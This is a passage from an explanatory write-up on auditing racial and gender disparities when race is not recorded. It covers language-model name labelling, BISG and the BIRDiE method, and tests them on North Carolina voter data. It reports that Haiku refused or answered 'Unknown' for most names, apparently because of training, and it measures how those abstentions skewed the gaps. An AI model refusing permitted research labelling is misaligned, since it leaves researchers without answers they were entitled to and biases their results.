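Selection reduced the registration gap by only 4 points, and misclassification reduced it by another 15. For age, selection alone doubled the gap. Haiku's labels made the age gap 6.0 years too large, and 4.4 years of that error came from the voters it left out.

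The error came mostly from the "Unknown" answers. Black voters who received that answer were 55.0 years old on average, so dropping them made the remaining Black voters look younger. Black voters whom Haiku refused to classify were younger than average, at 47.5, so dropping them offset part of the error. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger Black voters, though they cannot confirm this with their data. Counting each labelled Black voter more heavily would correct the number of Black voters but not their average age, because those labelled are younger on average than Black voters overall.

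Misclassification usually shrinks a gap, but here it widened the age gap by 1.6 years. Haiku tended to label younger Black voters correctly. The published averages imply that the Black voters it put in other groups were in their fifties, so excluding them lowered the Black group's average age further.

Every tool's hard labels understated the registration gap, by 36% to 65%. Haiku had the smallest error. Weighting by probabilities understated the gap more, by 58% to 81%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that weighting erases differences between people with the same name and address. In this sample those differences are large, because Black and White voters who share a surname and a neighbourhood still tend to register with different parties.

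### Filling the missing labels with a second tool

One remedy is to keep Haiku's labels and use another tool for the voters whose names it declined to label. With pyethnicity as the second tool, the measured age gap was 4.2 years, which is almost exactly right, because returning the missing voters to the comparison removed the selection error.

It also added wrong labels, because pyethnicity was right for only 66.6% of the voters Haiku left out. As a result, the measured registration gap fell from 33.8 points to 26.7, even further from the true 52.9. The age gap was accurate partly by luck, since the remaining errors happened to be small for age. The combination labelled 78.1% of all voters correctly, slightly fewer than pyethnicity alone.

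A coin would have done much worse. If an auditor had assigned each unlabelled White or Black voter to one of those two groups by a fair coin, about a fifth of the registration gap would have survived, or roughly 11 points. (This assumes that unlabelled voters register like others of their race, which is nearly true here.)

A missing label can also be evidence of a person's race. Suppose BISG gives a voter equal odds of being Black or Hispanic, and Haiku returns no label. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18% of Hispanic voters, so the chance that this voter is Black rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.18), or about 80%. Pipal and colleagues combined each model's answers with BISG in this way, treating refusals and "Unknown" as separate answers. The share of voters whose most likely race was correct rose from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. To use this method, an auditor needs a sample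 of people whose race is known to estimate how often the model leaves each group unlabelled.

### Getting a model to answer

Auditors can also try to make the model label everyone. Pipal and colleagues tested four ways of asking about gender on 200 Chinese names. The columns for the coin show what share of all 200 labels would match the majority gender, on average, if an auditor tossed a fair coin for the names left over:

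| Wording | Haiku: labelled | Haiku: labels matching | Haiku plus coin | Gemini: labelled | Gemini: labels matching | Gemini plus coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, female or unknown (used in the main test) | 8% | 94% | 54% | 26% | 94% | 61% |
| Describes research on Chinese scholars | 67% | 75% | 67% | 62% | 86% | 72% |
| Gives five labelled examples | 49% | 77% | 63% | 43% | 92% | 68% |
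| Asks which gender the name is more common for | 100% | 55% | 55% | 81% | 81% | 75% |

Every change that raised coverage lowered conditional accuracy. In most cases, the extra labels were still more accurate than chance, so the original wording lost useful information. The exception was Haiku under the last wording, when it labeled every name. Those labels matched the majority 55% of the time, barely better than the 54% from keeping its 16 original labels and tossing a coin for the other 184.

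For race, a request for "ethnic or cultural background" cut Haiku's coverage to 1%. Adding a voter's county to the request cut coverage from 54% to 31%, although the county makes race easier to infer. A request with a name and a place looks more like a question about a particular person, which Haiku's developer may have trained it to refuse. Evidence from a related task also points to training. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that abstentions came almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. The same open models rarely abstained without that training.

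Newer models label nearly everyone if the request doesn't offer "Unknown" as an option. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested 35 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2,000 voters in each of four Southern states. The request listed only White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. No model gave more than 27 unusable answers in any state.

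The wording of the request probably explains this better than the age of the models, because GPT-4o, from 2024, also labelled nearly everyone. When Dasanaike gave GPT-4o a much shorter request, 1,842 of its 2,000 answers were unusable. Neither study gave the newest models "Unknown" as an option, so we don't know whether they would answer "Unknown" less often than Haiku did.

Forcing a model to label every name removes selection but can add misclassification, so full coverage does not guarantee a better audit. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate model in all four states, at 75% to 81%, but GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-4o in every state. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of voters White in a sample where a quarter were White, and was right about only 33% of the sample.

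### How BIRDiE uses the outcome

BISG estimates a person's race from surname and address alone. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which starts from BISG's probabilities and then updates them with the outcome under study.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 people named Alder, each with an 80% chance of being Black, and 1,000 named Birch, each with a 20% chance. Everyone else in the example is White. Of the Alders, 60% are registered Democrats, and of the Birches, 30%. BIRDiE then works as follows:

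1. It makes a first estimate of each group's rate, for example by weighting. This gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%, for Black people and 36% for White people, a gap of 18 points.
2. It updates each person's probabilities, using the formula below. An Alder who is a Democrat now has an 86% chance of being Black, and an Alder who is not has a 74% chance.
3. It recalculates each group's rate with the updated probabilities. The rates become 60% and 30%, a gap of 29 points.
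4. It repeats the last two steps until the rates stop changing. The gap grows to 36 points, then 41, and settles at 50, with rates of 70% and 20%.

The update in step 2 is

new P(r) = P(r) × P(y | r) / Σ P(r′) × P(y | r′)

where P(r) is the BISG probability that the person belongs to group r, and P(y | r) is the current estimate of how common that person's outcome y is in group r. The sum runs over all groups.

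Only rates of 70% and 20% fit both surnames, since 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% is 60% and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% is 30%. Real data have thousands of surnames and only a few groups, so no set of rates fits perfectly, and BIRDiE searches for the best fit. It can also let the rates vary by place.

BIRDiE uses party registration to estimate the race of people with unlisted surnames, whereas a coin toss ignores it. Suppose another 500 people in the neighbourhood have unlisted surnames, half of them are Black, and they register as Democrats at the same rates as their neighbours of the same race. BISG gives each of them a 50% chance of being Black, and 45% are Democrats. Assigning race by coin toss, or weighting by the BISG probabilities, would show no racial gap in registration among them. BIRDiE raises the probability of being Black to 78% for the Democrats and lowers it to 27% for the rest, which restores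 the 50-point gap. Multiple imputation works for the same reason, because its probabilities also depend on the outcome. But unlisted names add no evidence about the size of the gap. BIRDiE estimates the gap from people with listed names and assumes it is the same for the others.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters, among whom Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. BIRDiE estimated this gap at 48.5 points, compared with 32.5 for hard labels and 24.1 for weighting. They also applied BIRDiE to 17 million tax returns, which do not record race, and estimated that 10.6% of White filers and 6.5% of Black filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction.

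BIRDiE was even more accurate in Pipal and colleagues' sample. The true White rate minus the Black rate was −0.529, and BIRDiE estimated −0.541 using BISG probabilities based on surname and county, an error of 0.012. Both tests used party registration in North Carolina, so they don't show how well the method would work on loan approvals or hiring decisions.

The error also depends on how an analyst sets up the model. When Pipal and colleagues used surnames alone and let the rates vary freely between counties, BIRDiE understated the gap by 12 points. Half the counties had fewer than 79 voters in the sample, too few to separate the groups. The researchers suggest comparing results from several versions of the model, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race. With surnames alone, three versions differed by up to 14.9 points and the worst was off by 12.0. Adding census tracts reduced the largest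 difference to 4.3 points and the largest error to 2.3. Close agreement is reassuring, but all the versions could share the same error.

### When BIRDiE should fail

BIRDiE assumes that a surname does not help predict the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, so White voters named Smith should be as likely to register as Democrats as their White neighbours named Thomas. Weighting assumes that White and Black neighbours named Smith are equally likely to register as Democrats. Chasalow and colleagues think BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible, and it plainly is for party registration.

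BIRDiE's assumption fails when someone acts on the name itself. A recruiter who avoids foreign-sounding surnames, or a campaign that uses surnames to choose which voters to contact, creates a link between surname and outcome within a race. In an audit of a classifier such as a CV screener, the assumption may be reasonable if the screener never receives the applicant's name. If the screener uses the name, weighting may be the better choice, provided that the auditor can estimate race from everything the screener uses.

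The assumption can also fail without discrimination. Asian surnames often indicate a family's country of origin, and income and education vary widely between those countries. A husband's surname causes a similar problem, as the voter data on intermarried women showed. McCartan and colleagues checked for such patterns by sorting surnames into nine groups by origin. Within a race, some groups differed in party registration, but adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by only about one percentage point on average.

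Differences between places can also bias BIRDiE's estimates. Dasanaike used a version of BIRDiE that ignored these differences. It gave the best estimates of racial gaps in party registration, but it overestimated the gaps in turnout and in living in a high-income neighbourhood, both of which vary from place to place. A language model's hard labels gave more accurate estimates of those two gaps.

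More accurate labels do not necessarily give better estimates of disparities. Adding the language models' answers to BISG improved individual predictions, but BIRDiE's error in the registration gap rose from 2.0 points to between 3.4 and 5.4. The increase is small enough to be due to chance. A likely reason for it is that the language models use the same surname as BISG, so the combined probabilities count that evidence twice and become overconfident, while BIRDiE relies on well-calibrated probabilities.

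### Why gender has no equivalent

Pipal and colleagues found no validated method of this kind for gender. Genderize.io returns probabilities, but weighting by them causes the same attenuation as it does for race.

BIRDiE's arithmetic would work with first names and two genders, but its assumption would be hard to justify because parents' choice of first name also reflects fashion, class and origin. American women named Dorothy, for example, tend to be older than those named Jessica, so a CV screener that rewards long experience would treat the two groups differently. BIRDiE could mistake part of that difference for a gender gap. McCartan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with adding first names to estimates of race.

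Addresses also help little, because most neighbourhoods have about as many women as men. An auditor who knows applicants' birth years could compare people of the same age, which would remove the link with age but not the links with class and origin. The method also cannot find a gender gap among names that the list splits evenly between women and men, or among unlisted names, unless other names in the file show how the two genders fare.

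North Carolina's voter file records gender as well as race, so a proper test is possible. Until someone runs one, Pipal and colleagues advise auditors to report the gap both with and without a second tool's labels, and to directly find out the gender of a sample of people. That sample should include people whom the tools left unlabelled.
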